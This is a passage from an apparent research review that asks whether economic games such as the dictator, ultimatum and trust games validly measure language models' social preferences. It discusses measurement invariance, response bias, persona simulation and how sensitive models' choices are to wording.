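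A researcher can easily create many personas by describing a hundred characters to one model and having it play each game as each of them. If the characters who give more also trust more, the model portrays generous people as more trusting. A novelist could portray people this way without being generous, so the correlation is evidence about how the model portrays people and not about its own values.

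Models may not even give an accurate picture of how people answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had them answer a workplace survey as those people. The best of 47 text-generating models scored 0.813 on an index of similarity to the human data, where 1 is a perfect match. A statistical simulation that used other employees' answers and no language model scored 0.824. A regression using details such as age and job predicted an individual's answers only 1.0% better than the answer frequencies of other employees did.

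A researcher can also treat different wordings of the instructions as respondents, by writing fifty versions, using each for both games, and checking whether the versions that raise gifts also raise trust. This shows whether the two choices respond to the same cues, but it does not compare anyone's values, because the same model gives every answer.

Repeated replies to one prompt are the worst data for testing whether a model's choices in two games are correlated. If each reply comes from a fresh conversation, there is no meaningful way to pair dictator game replies with trust game replies, so the expected correlation is zero however altruistic the model is. If a model gives $50 every time, as GPT-4o did, the correlation is undefined because the replies don't vary. Playing both games in one conversation can produce a correlation, but perhaps only because the model keeps its second answer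 consistent with its first.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, count each model in its default state as one respondent, reasoning that most people use it that way. They acknowledge that what makes up a "model individual" is still an open question.

### Does a test work the same way in people and models?

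Comparing a model's score with a person's requires measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a formal definition. If x is the score, w the level of the trait and v the population, a test is invariant when

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where F is the distribution of scores. Among respondents with the same amount of the trait, in other words, it makes no difference to the scores whether they are people or models.

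A simple formula for the dictator game is gift = a + b × altruism, plus noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gift is 5 + 5 × altruism for people and 25 + 5 × altruism for models. A gift of $30 then indicates an altruism of 5 in a person but only 1 in a model. Because b is the same, an extra $10 still means two more points of altruism in either group. Psychologists call having the same b *metric invariance*, and it allows comparisons of differences but not of levels. Comparing levels requires *strong invariance*, in which a is the same too. If b is zero for models, their gifts do not measure altruism.

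*Position* (2025), which urges researchers to stop testing AI systems with human tests, treats invariance as a precondition for interpreting a model's score like a person's. Human questionnaires have generally failed invariance checks. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* estimated the equivalent of b for the questions in a personality test and found substantially different values for models and humans.

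Meyer and colleagues found a more basic failure in how language models answer questionnaires. Good questionnaires include reversed items, so that an anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool". People's average answers to the two kinds of item should therefore be negatively correlated. Among 20,993 people, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits. Among 56 language models, they ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with the other.

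From such a correlation, ρ, Meyer and colleagues calculate how much of the systematic variation comes from a tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of the question:

share due to response bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, the tendency to worry and be easily upset, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounts for 9% of the variation among people and 84% among models. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 9–16% of the variation among people and 81–90% among models.

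This bias can make a poor test look excellent. When an instrument had few or no reversed items, models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. When about half of the items were reversed, the average correlation fell to nearly zero. The pattern held for both questionnaires and behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries, so asking models to make choices instead of describing themselves does not avoid the problem.

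The study covered personality and attitudes to risk but not social preferences. Most of the models it tested were fairly small. The ten commercial models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the others and 0.09 for the average human. More capable models may be less biased still, but someone would have to test them on the games.

A researcher can test whether a model has a stable preference by asking how much of $100 it will give away and, in a separate conversation, how much it will keep. A model with a stable preference for giving $30 answers 30 and then 70, while one that favours low numbers answers 30 both times. The researcher cannot tell from this test why a model gives the most common answer, 50, to both questions. The model may have a firm preference for equality or a habit of naming the middle of the range. To tell these apart, the researcher needs a version in which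 an equal outcome requires a number other than 50. If the researcher triples every gift, for example, giving $25 leaves both players with $75.

Some researchers think that invariance is too strict a standard. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values for language models, builds on an index of "emancipative values", which roughly means support for personal freedom and equal opportunities. Its background discussion notes that the index lacks invariance across human cultures, and that the index's creator, Welzel, rejects the strict requirement. His objection is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a test because it works slightly differently in people and models. It does not resolve the problem Meyer and colleagues found, since a measure on which models endorse both a statement and its opposite is flawed for models even without a comparison to people.

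### Checking answers that cannot be right or wrong

Researchers cannot score a gift in a dictator game as right or wrong, because there is no correct amount to give. Economists have the same difficulty when they ask people what a clean river is worth to them, because there is no market price to check the answer against. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) adapts the tests that economists developed for such surveys and tries some of them on language models.

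| Concept | What it asks about a language model | In Alexander and Kling's study |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the task pose the intended question, or could the model be recalling a known test? | Original survey wording, with the name of the water-quality scale left out |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers respond to what should matter and ignore what should not? | Effects of cost, size of the improvement and income |
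| Convergent validity | Do different prompts, formats and scoring methods agree? | Votes compared with open-ended answers and human estimates |
| Criterion validity | Does the model do what it says? | Not assessed |
| Reliability | Are the results stable across samples, reruns and versions? | Ten replies per question |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the setup reward telling users what they want to hear? | Not tested |
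| Consequentiality | Does the model act differently when it believes the stakes are real? | Not tested |

The survey came from a 2023 study in which households voted on whether to pay a yearly tax for five years to improve water quality. Alexander and Kling told each model that it was advising a family of four and asked for a yes or no vote. They combined nine improvements, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes, and collected ten replies per combination from each of six models, for a total of 16,200 votes. Casting the models as advisers makes failures easier to interpret, because an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake, while a person who votes that way may just have odd preferences.

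The most basic requirement is that support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round replies, even when a family earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the water was far from the family's home, but voted yes at almost any tax when it was nearby. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved as economic theory predicts. Their support fell to 0% and 8%, respectively, at $3,000.

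Alexander and Kling also checked whether each model would pay at least as much to clean up a whole region as to clean up the family's local area within it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight. No model's willingness to pay fell as income rose, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that accepts every price offered passes this test automatically.

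Haiku's answers also changed with the form of the question. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted yes to $3,000 every time for a family with a lower income. The new models' valuations were also far from human ones. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's were about four times the human average and Terra's about six times. Alexander and Kling never swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", so the older models' frequent yes votes may partly reflect a preference for one of the words.

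A model that passes these tests has coherent answers, but they may not be correct. It could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income that shrinks with distance, and Alexander and Kling say that their tests cannot distinguish this from actually weighing the options. Similarly, a model that gives more to poorer recipients in economic games, and more when giving is cheap, makes coherent choices, but it may have learned them from descriptions of how altruists behave.

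### When prediction is enough

A test that only has to predict does not need all this effort. The psychologist Anastasi, whom Cronbach and Meehl quote, held that a test can be validated objectively only against a specific criterion, and that any claim beyond this is "pure speculation". An employer who uses a test with blocks to select workers only needs the scores to predict good work.

This view suits the company with a negotiating agent, because the company needs only a score that predicts the agent's concessions. Influences that would spoil a measure of altruism may even improve that prediction. As Messick notes, a knowledge test that also demands good reading is a flawed measure of knowledge but a useful predictor of performance in work that requires both. But the company needs evidence about its own agent in varied negotiations, because a correlation across 25 models would show which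 models concede most, not when its own agent will concede.

Prediction is also enough for researchers who want models to stand in for human subjects, as long as the models' answers match people's answers on questions that were not used to tune the models.

Cronbach and Meehl reply that people often want predictions for situations nobody has tested. A counsellor cannot look up the correlation between a test score and every crisis a client might face, and so relies on a general idea such as anxiety. Likewise, a company that moves its agent from bargaining over prices to settling complaints has no measured correlation to rely on, so it needs to know why the agent gave money away. Prediction is also not enough to establish what a model values, because a claim about values is a claim about why the model behaves as it does.

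### Testable requirements

A claim that an economic game measures a model's altruism should meet the following requirements, each of which it could fail:

1. The researcher defines altruism and records, before collecting data, which changes to the game should raise the gift, lower it or leave it alone.
2. The report states whether the respondents are models, personas, wordings or repeated replies, and counts only independent ones.
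3. The average gift stays about the same when the researcher reruns the game, and the report includes refusals and invalid answers.
4. Answers to "how much will you give?" and "how much will you keep?" add up to the full amount, including in versions where an equal outcome is not the middle number.
5. Gifts correlate more strongly with altruism measured in a different format than with unrelated traits measured in the same format.
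6. Gifts increase when the recipient is needier or when giving costs less, and do not change with the players' labels or the order of the options.
7. Before comparing levels of altruism in people and models, the researcher shows that the same gift indicates the same level in both.
8. Gifts predict helpful or costly behaviour outside the games, in a setting that the researcher named in advance.
9. Changing whatever the researcher identifies as altruism inside the model changes gifts and other altruistic choices, but not answers to unrelated questions that also ask for a number.

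## Do language models play the games as people do?

Many studies test only whether models choose the same amounts as people, which is simpler than testing the requirements above. Some models come close to a human average in some games, but their choices usually vary much less than people's, and they often respond differently from people when the game changes.

### From early claims to newer models

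In 2023 the economist John Horton argued that a language model is an implicit computational model of a person, because it learns from human writing and its developers design it to respond as people do. Horton called such a model *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of economic theory, and suggested that economists could try out experiments on it before paying people to take part. In 2024 Mei and colleagues proposed the behavioural Turing test that Saxena and colleagues later used. A model can beat real people on this test by always giving the most common human answer.

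Horton's first results came from versions of GPT-3 that are now obsolete. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model. They used dictator games with only two options. In one, 52% of people had chosen 400 each over an option with a larger total. When the prompt gave them no preferences, Llama leaned towards its own payoff and the other three towards the largest total. None of them chose much like people, even though the original study was almost certainly in their training data.

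### Offers in the ultimatum game

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models repeat an ultimatum game experiment that Andersen and colleagues published in 2011. In the original, villagers in northeast India divided sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator game with similar instructions. They asked each question 150 times and told the model it already had either nothing or 493 rupees.

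| Player | Average ultimatum offer | Offers more than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Villagers | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

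Four models offered more than the villagers at every stake and two offered less at every stake. The other four offered more at some stakes and less at others.

An offer of 19% is low for people, who offer about 40% in most ultimatum experiments. Andersen and colleagues wanted low offers so they could see how responders treated them, so their instructions explained that a responder who cares only about money will accept anything, and that the smallest offer would then earn the proposer the most. Polachek and colleagues kept this passage. GPT-5.1's offer of 45% looks very generous compared with the villagers' offers, but it is ordinary compared with what most other people offer. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro may simply have followed the passage's suggestion to offer little.

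The averages also don't show how players responded to the stakes. The villagers offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Claude Opus 4.1 had almost the same average as the villagers, but its offers rose and fell with no steady trend. Of the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro made steadily lower offers, and they were tiny to begin with. Starting wealth made no significant difference to the villagers' offers, but nine of the ten models offered less when they already had 493 rupees.

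People typically offer more in the ultimatum game than they give as dictators. Only half of the models did so, and Polachek and colleagues conclude that the others did not understand the difference between the games. The prompts could also explain this result. Both prompts recommended a low offer, but the ultimatum prompt gave a much longer argument for it, which could have lowered ultimatum offers. The test also gives the wrong result for players who want an equal split for its own sake, because they offer half in both games and so appear not to understand the threat of rejection.

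### Who the model plays for and against

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) ran ultimatum games on six models without giving them any hint about the best offer. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the responder was a person or another AI, and whether the model played for itself or advised a human user. Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Mistral 7B also offered more than half, at 62.3%.

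Llama 3.3 70B offered 44.1% on average, within the 40–50% typical of people, but this average combines very different offers. In Araujo and Uhlig's regression, the model's estimated offer in a $10 game against another AI was about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a user.

The explanations models wrote with their offers suggest that some generous offers were meant to avoid rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, writing that this would make acceptance most likely. If that was the real reason, the offer was a badly judged attempt to earn money rather than altruism. But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the very generous offers come from training that rewards models for being helpful and polite, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

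They also calculated how much money each proposer gave up. They assumed that a person accepts any offer of at least 25%, and that an AI responder accepts whatever the proposing model had said it would accept in that role. The measure is

share given up = (best possible payoff − actual payoff) / best possible payoff

When a proposer splits $100 with a human responder, the proposer's best possible payoff is $75. A proposer who offers $50 keeps $50, a third less than the best payoff, and one who offers $10 ends up with nothing.

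Araujo and Uhlig could compare AI and human responders for five models playing for themselves. Four gave up significantly more when the responder was human. Mistral's loss rose from 11% to 65% and GPT-5 mini's from 8% to 60%. Araujo and Uhlig read this as another possible sign of excessive politeness, but both generous and stingy offers can produce a loss. GPT-5 mini offered people only about 17% on average, so much of its loss came from offers too low for the assumed person to accept. DeepSeek's model showed the reverse pattern when it advised a user, giving up 100% against an AI and 31% against a person.

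### Trust and the partner's behaviour

In the trust game, models can make the same first move as people and then play quite differently. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) compared the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, tested between November 2023 and January 2024, with 82 women who had played in an earlier experiment. Each player started with 12 points. The sender could give the other player 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent.

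In a single round, people and chatbots sent about half of their points. The chatbots then returned between 23% and 32% of what the receiver held, compared with 17% for people. If the sender passed on 8 points, the receiver held 36. The sender would get back about 6 points at a return of 17%, losing 2, and about 11.5 at a return of 32%, gaining 3.5.

The differences grew when the same two players met for six rounds. Claude opened by sending over 60% of its points, much as people did, but ChatGPT-4 and Bard still sent only about half. People rewarded generosity and punished selfishness. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, the human sender sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely changed what they sent, and Claude sent about 2 points less. The models mostly lacked the responsiveness to a partner that makes human sending look like trust.

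The procedure may explain part of this. Ou and colleagues asked each chatbot to play both roles, five six-round games at a time, so it had no separate partner to respond to. These chatbots are also several generations old.

### Averages and distributions

A model can match the human average even if its choices are distributed very differently from people's. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) ran 10,000 dictator games on each of ten models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families, giving the model a randomly generated persona in each game that included an age, an income and a personality type. Most models' gifts still clustered at nothing and at half. Human gifts have peaks there too, but about 42% of the people in Engel's meta-analysis gave something other than nothing, half or everything. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to a continuous spread. Larger models were not consistently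 more human-like than smaller ones.

The personas did not have consistent effects either. A higher household income raised gifts in the Llama and Gemma models and lowered them in the Qwen and Phi models. None of the demographic details that Ma compared with human studies affected GPT-4o's gifts as they affect people's. Ma analysed only the runs in which a model worked out both players' payoffs correctly. These were 96% of the runs for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the results for the weakest models describe a small and perhaps unusual part of their behaviour.

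More capable models still do not play the games as people do. Saxena and colleagues compared eight recent language models with people in seven roles, six from the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games and one from a game about risk. They divided the possible choices into ten ranges and measured the distance between each model's distribution and the human one. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon were both further from the human distribution than a player who picks one of the ten ranges at random, by roughly 15% of the full range of choices. Yet both did far better than the random player on the behavioural Turing test. They are good at finding a typical human answer but give it more often than people do.

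### Does reasoning make models less generous?

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing in almost all of Polachek and colleagues' dictator games, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. In one ultimatum reply, it wrote that people in experiments reject low offers and that proposers commonly offer 30–40%, then discussed whether 20% or 25% might be enough. This behavior looks like evidence that reasoning makes a model selfish.

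But R1 differs from the other models in much more than its reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro made even lower offers without writing out any reasoning first. A smaller relative of R1, which also reasons before answering, offered 33% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, and about 54% when it played for itself against another AI with $10 at stake. Polachek and colleagues mentioned in their prompt that a low offer pays best, but Araujo and Uhlig did not. Reasoning may lead a model to follow the argument in its prompt further, which would make it selfish under some instructions and not others.

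Running the same model with and without reasoning is a fairer test. Saxena and colleagues found that with reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, made choices closer to the human distribution by about 9% of the range and won the behavioural Turing test more often. However, they also used a higher temperature with reasoning (1.0 instead of 0.7), as the developer recommends, and this by itself would make the answers more varied. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed little between its default setting and a low reasoning setting. These scores measure resemblance to people, not whether the models became more or less generous. For the dictator game alone, Ma found that a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was no more human-like than the models that did not reason.

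### Attempts to reproduce human variety

If a model on its own behaves like one rather repetitive person, researchers can ask it to play many different people. Horton and colleagues told models to care only about their own payoff, only about fairness or only about the total payoff, and the models followed these instructions almost perfectly. They then looked for the mix of the three personas that best matched people's choices in the simple dictator games. For GPT-4o, the best mix was 53% selfish, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness. When they tested the mixes on new two-stage games, the average squared error fell by about half, but a typical miss was still about 31 percentage points, down from 43.

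*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) based its personas on real people who had taken the six-question social value orientation test and then played the *centipede game*. In this game, two players take turns. On each turn, a player can take 75% of a pot of money, leaving the other with 25%, or pass and let the pot grow. After six passes, the players get nothing or split the pot equally, depending on the version. A self-interested player who expects the other to be self-interested too takes the money on the first turn.

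Saponara and colleagues showed each of eight models a participant's test answers, told it to act accordingly, and recorded the probability that it would take the money at each turn. More prosocial profiles generally made the models pass more often, as prosocial people do. The average error fell by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the version that ends with an equal split. Tossing a coin at every turn still fitted the human data better than six of the eight models did in the first version and three in the second.

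Jackson and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 numerical trait scores instead of real test answers. They had it play ten game roles under thousands of these trait profiles and compared its choices with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people. For each role, they found the mix of profiles that came closest to the human distribution. Profiles with only three traits reproduced most of the variety in human choices in most roles. But this test is lenient, because it allows a different mix of profiles for every game.

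For each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, Jackson and colleagues looked for a single profile that would fit all of that person's choices. A single trait reduced the median error from 28.8% of the range of choices, with no profile, to 13.2%. For about a quarter of the people, no profile brought the error down to 10%.

Their most demanding test was to choose a person's profile from some games and use it to predict that person's choice in another. The error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the game being predicted, compared with 1.43 times for guessing with a randomly drawn human choice. The profiles therefore carry information about individuals, though the 1.11 figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever number of traits worked best for each game.

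| Study | What the researchers gave the model | Measure of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horton and colleagues | Mix of three personas | Mean squared error, two-stage games | 0.182 | 0.094 |
| Saponara and colleagues | Real people's test answers | Mean absolute error, ending with nothing | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Saponara and colleagues | Real people's test answers | Mean absolute error, ending with an equal split | 0.46 | 0.28 |
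| Jackson and colleagues | Score on one trait | Median error per person, as a share of the range | 0.288 | 0.132 |

The errors measure different things, so they can show improvement within a row but not which method is best.

Saxena and colleagues also tested *decision models*, a kind of AI that assigns a probability to each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. The four best decision models were significantly closer to the human distribution than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons. Much of this advantage may come from spreading probability widely. The best of the four was closer to the human distribution than a random player was by only 2.4% of the range, and another, Jev, was further away than the random player.

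### What a match or a mismatch can show

A program that gives $50 with probability 0.56 and otherwise gives nothing will match the human average of $28 in the dictator game, even though it has no concern for the recipient and no representation of one. Matching the whole distribution of human choices is harder, but it still wouldn't show that a model gives for the same reasons people do, because the distribution only records how often people chose each amount.

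In Jackson and colleagues' study, the three traits that best reproduced human play across the ten roles were risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Altruism and fairness were not among them, but this does not show that they play no part in how people share money. The researchers also tried traits that should be irrelevant, such as a liking for the colour orange or the amount of milk a person takes in coffee. Even one of these substantially improved the fit to individuals, because changing the trait's score varied the model's choices, which gave the fitting procedure more to choose from. The economic traits improved the fit more, so the wording of the trait does matter. But a good fit does not establish what motivates people, as Jackson and colleagues warn, or what motivates the model.

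If people and models changed their choices in the same way when the game changed, that would be stronger evidence of a shared cause. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the villagers' average but responded differently to higher stakes. The early chatbots matched what people sent in a single round but responded differently to a partner over several rounds. In both cases, the models' averages probably had different causes from people's.

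Failing to match people is equally weak evidence that a model has no values, because a single person with firm principles would not reproduce a population's spread of choices either. Someone who gave exactly half in every dictator game would be as far from the human distribution as GPT-4o was when it gave $50 a hundred times in a row, but nobody would say that this person lacked a sense of fairness. Either a stable value or a fixed habit would produce a narrow spread.

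Some mismatches have nothing to do with values. Three of the eight models in the centipede study passed the comprehension test less than 23% of the time, and the choices of a model that misunderstands the payoffs reveal little about what it would choose if it understood them. Other mismatches may be reasonable. Llama 3.3 70B offered far less when it advised a user than when it played for itself, but an adviser has good reason to be more careful with a client's money.

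Inconsistency among a model's own choices is more informative than how much those choices differ from people's. Saponara and colleagues gave models the social value orientation test without a persona and found no relation between their scores and how they played the centipede game. With only eight models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate one. But some scores changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options, and GPT-5.4 went from selfish to prosocial when they asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own.

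## Do a model's choices survive a change of wording?

A model that gives money away because it values the other player's welfare should give about the same amount when a researcher rewords the prompt without changing the people, the money or the options. Many models don't, and some change their choices when the options are reordered or the instructions appear as a table instead of a paragraph. But a rewording can also change the situation, for example by describing the other player as a friend instead of a stranger. Giving more to a friend is not inconsistent, so researchers have to decide which shifts count as evidence against a stable value.

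### Testing whether a rule carries over

Dong and colleagues divide each prompt into two parts. The payoff-relevant part, x, covers the stake, the available actions, the players' roles and what each outcome pays. The rest, z, covers details such as whether the prompt calls the proposer "Employee 47" or "Player A". Prompts with the same x but a different z are payoff-equivalent. If exactly one way of behaving is best for a user at each x, a model that always does what is best for that user must behave the same way whatever z is. If two actions were equally good, the wording could change which one the model chose without making the user worse off.

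They tested this on the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games and on three other tasks: a choice between two lotteries, a two-player game with a table of payoffs, and a guessing game won by whoever comes closest to a set multiple of the average guess. They used ChatGPT to produce 40 payoff-equivalent versions of each task. In the dictator game, the money is a surprise bonus at work in one version and the surplus from a research project in another. They also varied the numbers, so that the dictator had between $250 and $2,000 to divide.

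The test has four steps:

1. Choose some of the wordings and fit a linear rule that predicts the model's choice from x alone.
2. Use this rule to predict the model's choices under a wording that played no part in the fitting.
3. Fit a second rule of the same kind on some of the choices made under the new wording.
4. Compare the two rules' predictions on the remaining choices under the new wording.

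Suppose a model gives away half of the money when it is described as a bonus but only 40% when it is described as a research surplus. With $1,000 to divide, the model would give $500 under the first wording and $400 under the second, so a rule that accurately predicts its gifts under one wording would be wrong under the other.

To compare the rules, Dong and colleagues use *total variation distance*, which measures how far two probability distributions P and Q differ:

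TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

The sum runs over all possible outcomes i. If one rule predicts an equal split in 90% of cases and no gift in 10%, while another predicts them in 60% and 40% of cases respectively, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. In the study, each outcome pairs a rule's prediction with the model's actual choice, and the researchers sort the predictions into 20 ranges before counting.

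The distance averaged 0.349 across all seven tasks and four models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1), with and without chain-of-thought prompting.

| Task | Average distance | Number of possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 0.052 | 2 |
| Two-player payoff table | about 0.200 | 2 |
| Guessing game | about 0.200 | 11 to 51 |
| Public goods game | 0.464 | 301 to 2,001 |
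| Ultimatum game | 0.480 | 50,001 to 200,001 |
| Dictator game | 0.525 | 251 to 2,001 |
| Trust game | 0.525 | 1,001 to 10,001 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that behaviour carries over least well in tasks that evoke fairness, cooperation or reciprocity. These are also the tasks in which the model names an amount of money, and that alone could increase the distance.

### How much of the distance comes from wording?

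The distance between two rules depends on how often the model's actual choices repeat, even when the rules disagree equally. Suppose that across two test cases, one rule makes a low prediction and then a high one, while the other does the reverse. If the model chose lottery A both times, both rules pair A once with a low prediction and once with a high one, so the distance is 0. If the model gave $412 and then $655, the rules have no pair in common, so the distance is 1. Lottery choices repeat far more often than dollar amounts, so the lottery's low score partly reflects how few answers it allows.

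A small difference between rules can also produce a large distance. If a model usually gives half in the dictator game, its predicted gifts run from $125 to $1,000, divided into 20 ranges of about $44 each. A second rule that always predicts $23 more than the first would put about half of its predictions in a different range. The distance would then be about 0.5, although $23 is only about 4% of the average gift.

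Chance also contributes to the differences between wordings, because two rules fitted on separate samples of replies to the same wording would not match exactly. Dong and colleagues do not report how much such rules would differ. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows why this baseline matters. Among prompts that ask models to grade text, features such as length and syntax appeared to account for 26–48% of the variation in how well the models' grades agreed, but random groupings of the prompts accounted for just as much.

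Other results from Dong and colleagues give a better idea of the size of the effect. They predicted choices held out from the fitting, first from the payoffs alone and then from the payoffs and the wording together. Adding the wording raised the share of variation explained by 7.6 percentage points when models answered directly and by 3.4 points when they reasoned first. The gain is unlikely to be chance, because useless information does not usually improve predictions of new data. With direct answers, the gain was largest, at 18.4 points, in the two-player game with a payoff table, not in a game about sharing money. When predicting choices under a new wording, a rule fitted to other wordings made errors only about 3% larger than a rule fitted to that wording, or 1% larger when models reasoned first. So wording affects these models' choices, but on average much less than a distance of 0.525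 seems to imply.

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. It reduced the distance in the trust and public goods games, barely changed it in the dictator game, and raised it by 0.093 in the ultimatum game. About 89% of the reasoning in the ultimatum game mentioned fairness. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can make a model more sensitive to the story around the payoffs. A model's written reasoning was also more similar within one wording than between different wordings with equivalent payoffs.

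The study also tested DeepSeek-R1, whose choices carried over from one wording to another about as well as those of the best smaller models. But it tested DeepSeek-R1 only on the lotteries, the guessing game and the payoff table, none of which involves sharing money. The other four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The study therefore doesn't show whether a strong reasoning model would divide money in the same way under all 40 wordings.

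### Changes that should make no difference

The fairest tests of a stable value change only how the prompt presents the situation. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game by hand and ran each one ten times on each of eight models. Most models usually gave half. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely gave any other share, whatever the wording, amount or currency, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini and Mixtral were much more erratic. Gemini was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin".

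Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt. Replacing "You are a helpful assistant" with another short sentence had little effect on most models. They then tried longer system prompts from four commercial chatbots, none of them written for dividing money. DeepSeek's prompt made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, while Claude's prompt had little effect. The amount a model gives under a one-line system prompt may therefore differ from what it gives inside a product.

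The answer format also affects models' choices. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of amount with a menu of 21 options, the average choice changed by a statistically significant amount in 11 of 20 comparisons (four models in five game roles). Adding a persona did so in 35.7% of comparisons. These figures don't show how large the changes were. For a model whose answers hardly vary, such as GPT-4o, even a very small shift would be statistically significant.

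A model can make coherent choices under each of two answer formats and still choose differently when the format changes. Wang and colleagues asked models to make 25 decisions about dividing a budget and checked whether a single set of preferences could explain all of them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 passed this test almost perfectly with either format, yet both changed their choices in about half of the games when the format changed.

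Changing the order of the options is a cleaner test, because every outcome remains available. Saponara and colleagues found that reversing the options in the social value orientation test lowered the models' average score. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 nano became less prosocial, whereas GPT-5.4 became more so. Labels can also affect choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models favoured the action called "A", even when "B" came first. Researchers therefore have to swap the labels and the positions separately.

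A model can have a good reason to respond to the order of options. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, gave 15 models games in which two players succeed by picking the same option. Shuffling the options cut the success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, though GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost only 3 to 6 points. Picking the first option is a sensible way to match a partner who sees the same list, so the drop is weak evidence of what these models value.

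Layout produced the largest shift. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told models to be strategic and to maximise their own payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presenting this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by 76 percentage points between two of these layouts. The same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point. A small initial difference can grow over ten rounds as the players react to each other, so the gap might be narrower in a single round. A 76-point gap is still very hard to reconcile with a stable preference for or against cooperation.

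*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that researchers exaggerate the effects of wording. In tests on six benchmarks, much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring methods that rejected correct answers the model had phrased differently. This is a smaller problem in economic games, where the answer is usually a number or a letter. Dong and colleagues used a second model to extract each choice, and found no errors when they checked 280 of them by hand.

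The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.4, are a generation older than GPT-6 Sol, which Saxena and colleagues compared with people. Stronger models did better in some of the tests, which suggests that the problem may be shrinking, but GPT-5.2's response to a change of layout shows that a capable model can still be inconsistent.

### When new words describe a new situation

People respond to wording too. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, and far more cooperated in the "Community Game" than in the "Wall Street Game". Few would conclude that these players had no values. The players inferred from the name what kind of behaviour was normal and what to expect from the other player, and a person with stable values can reasonably act on both.

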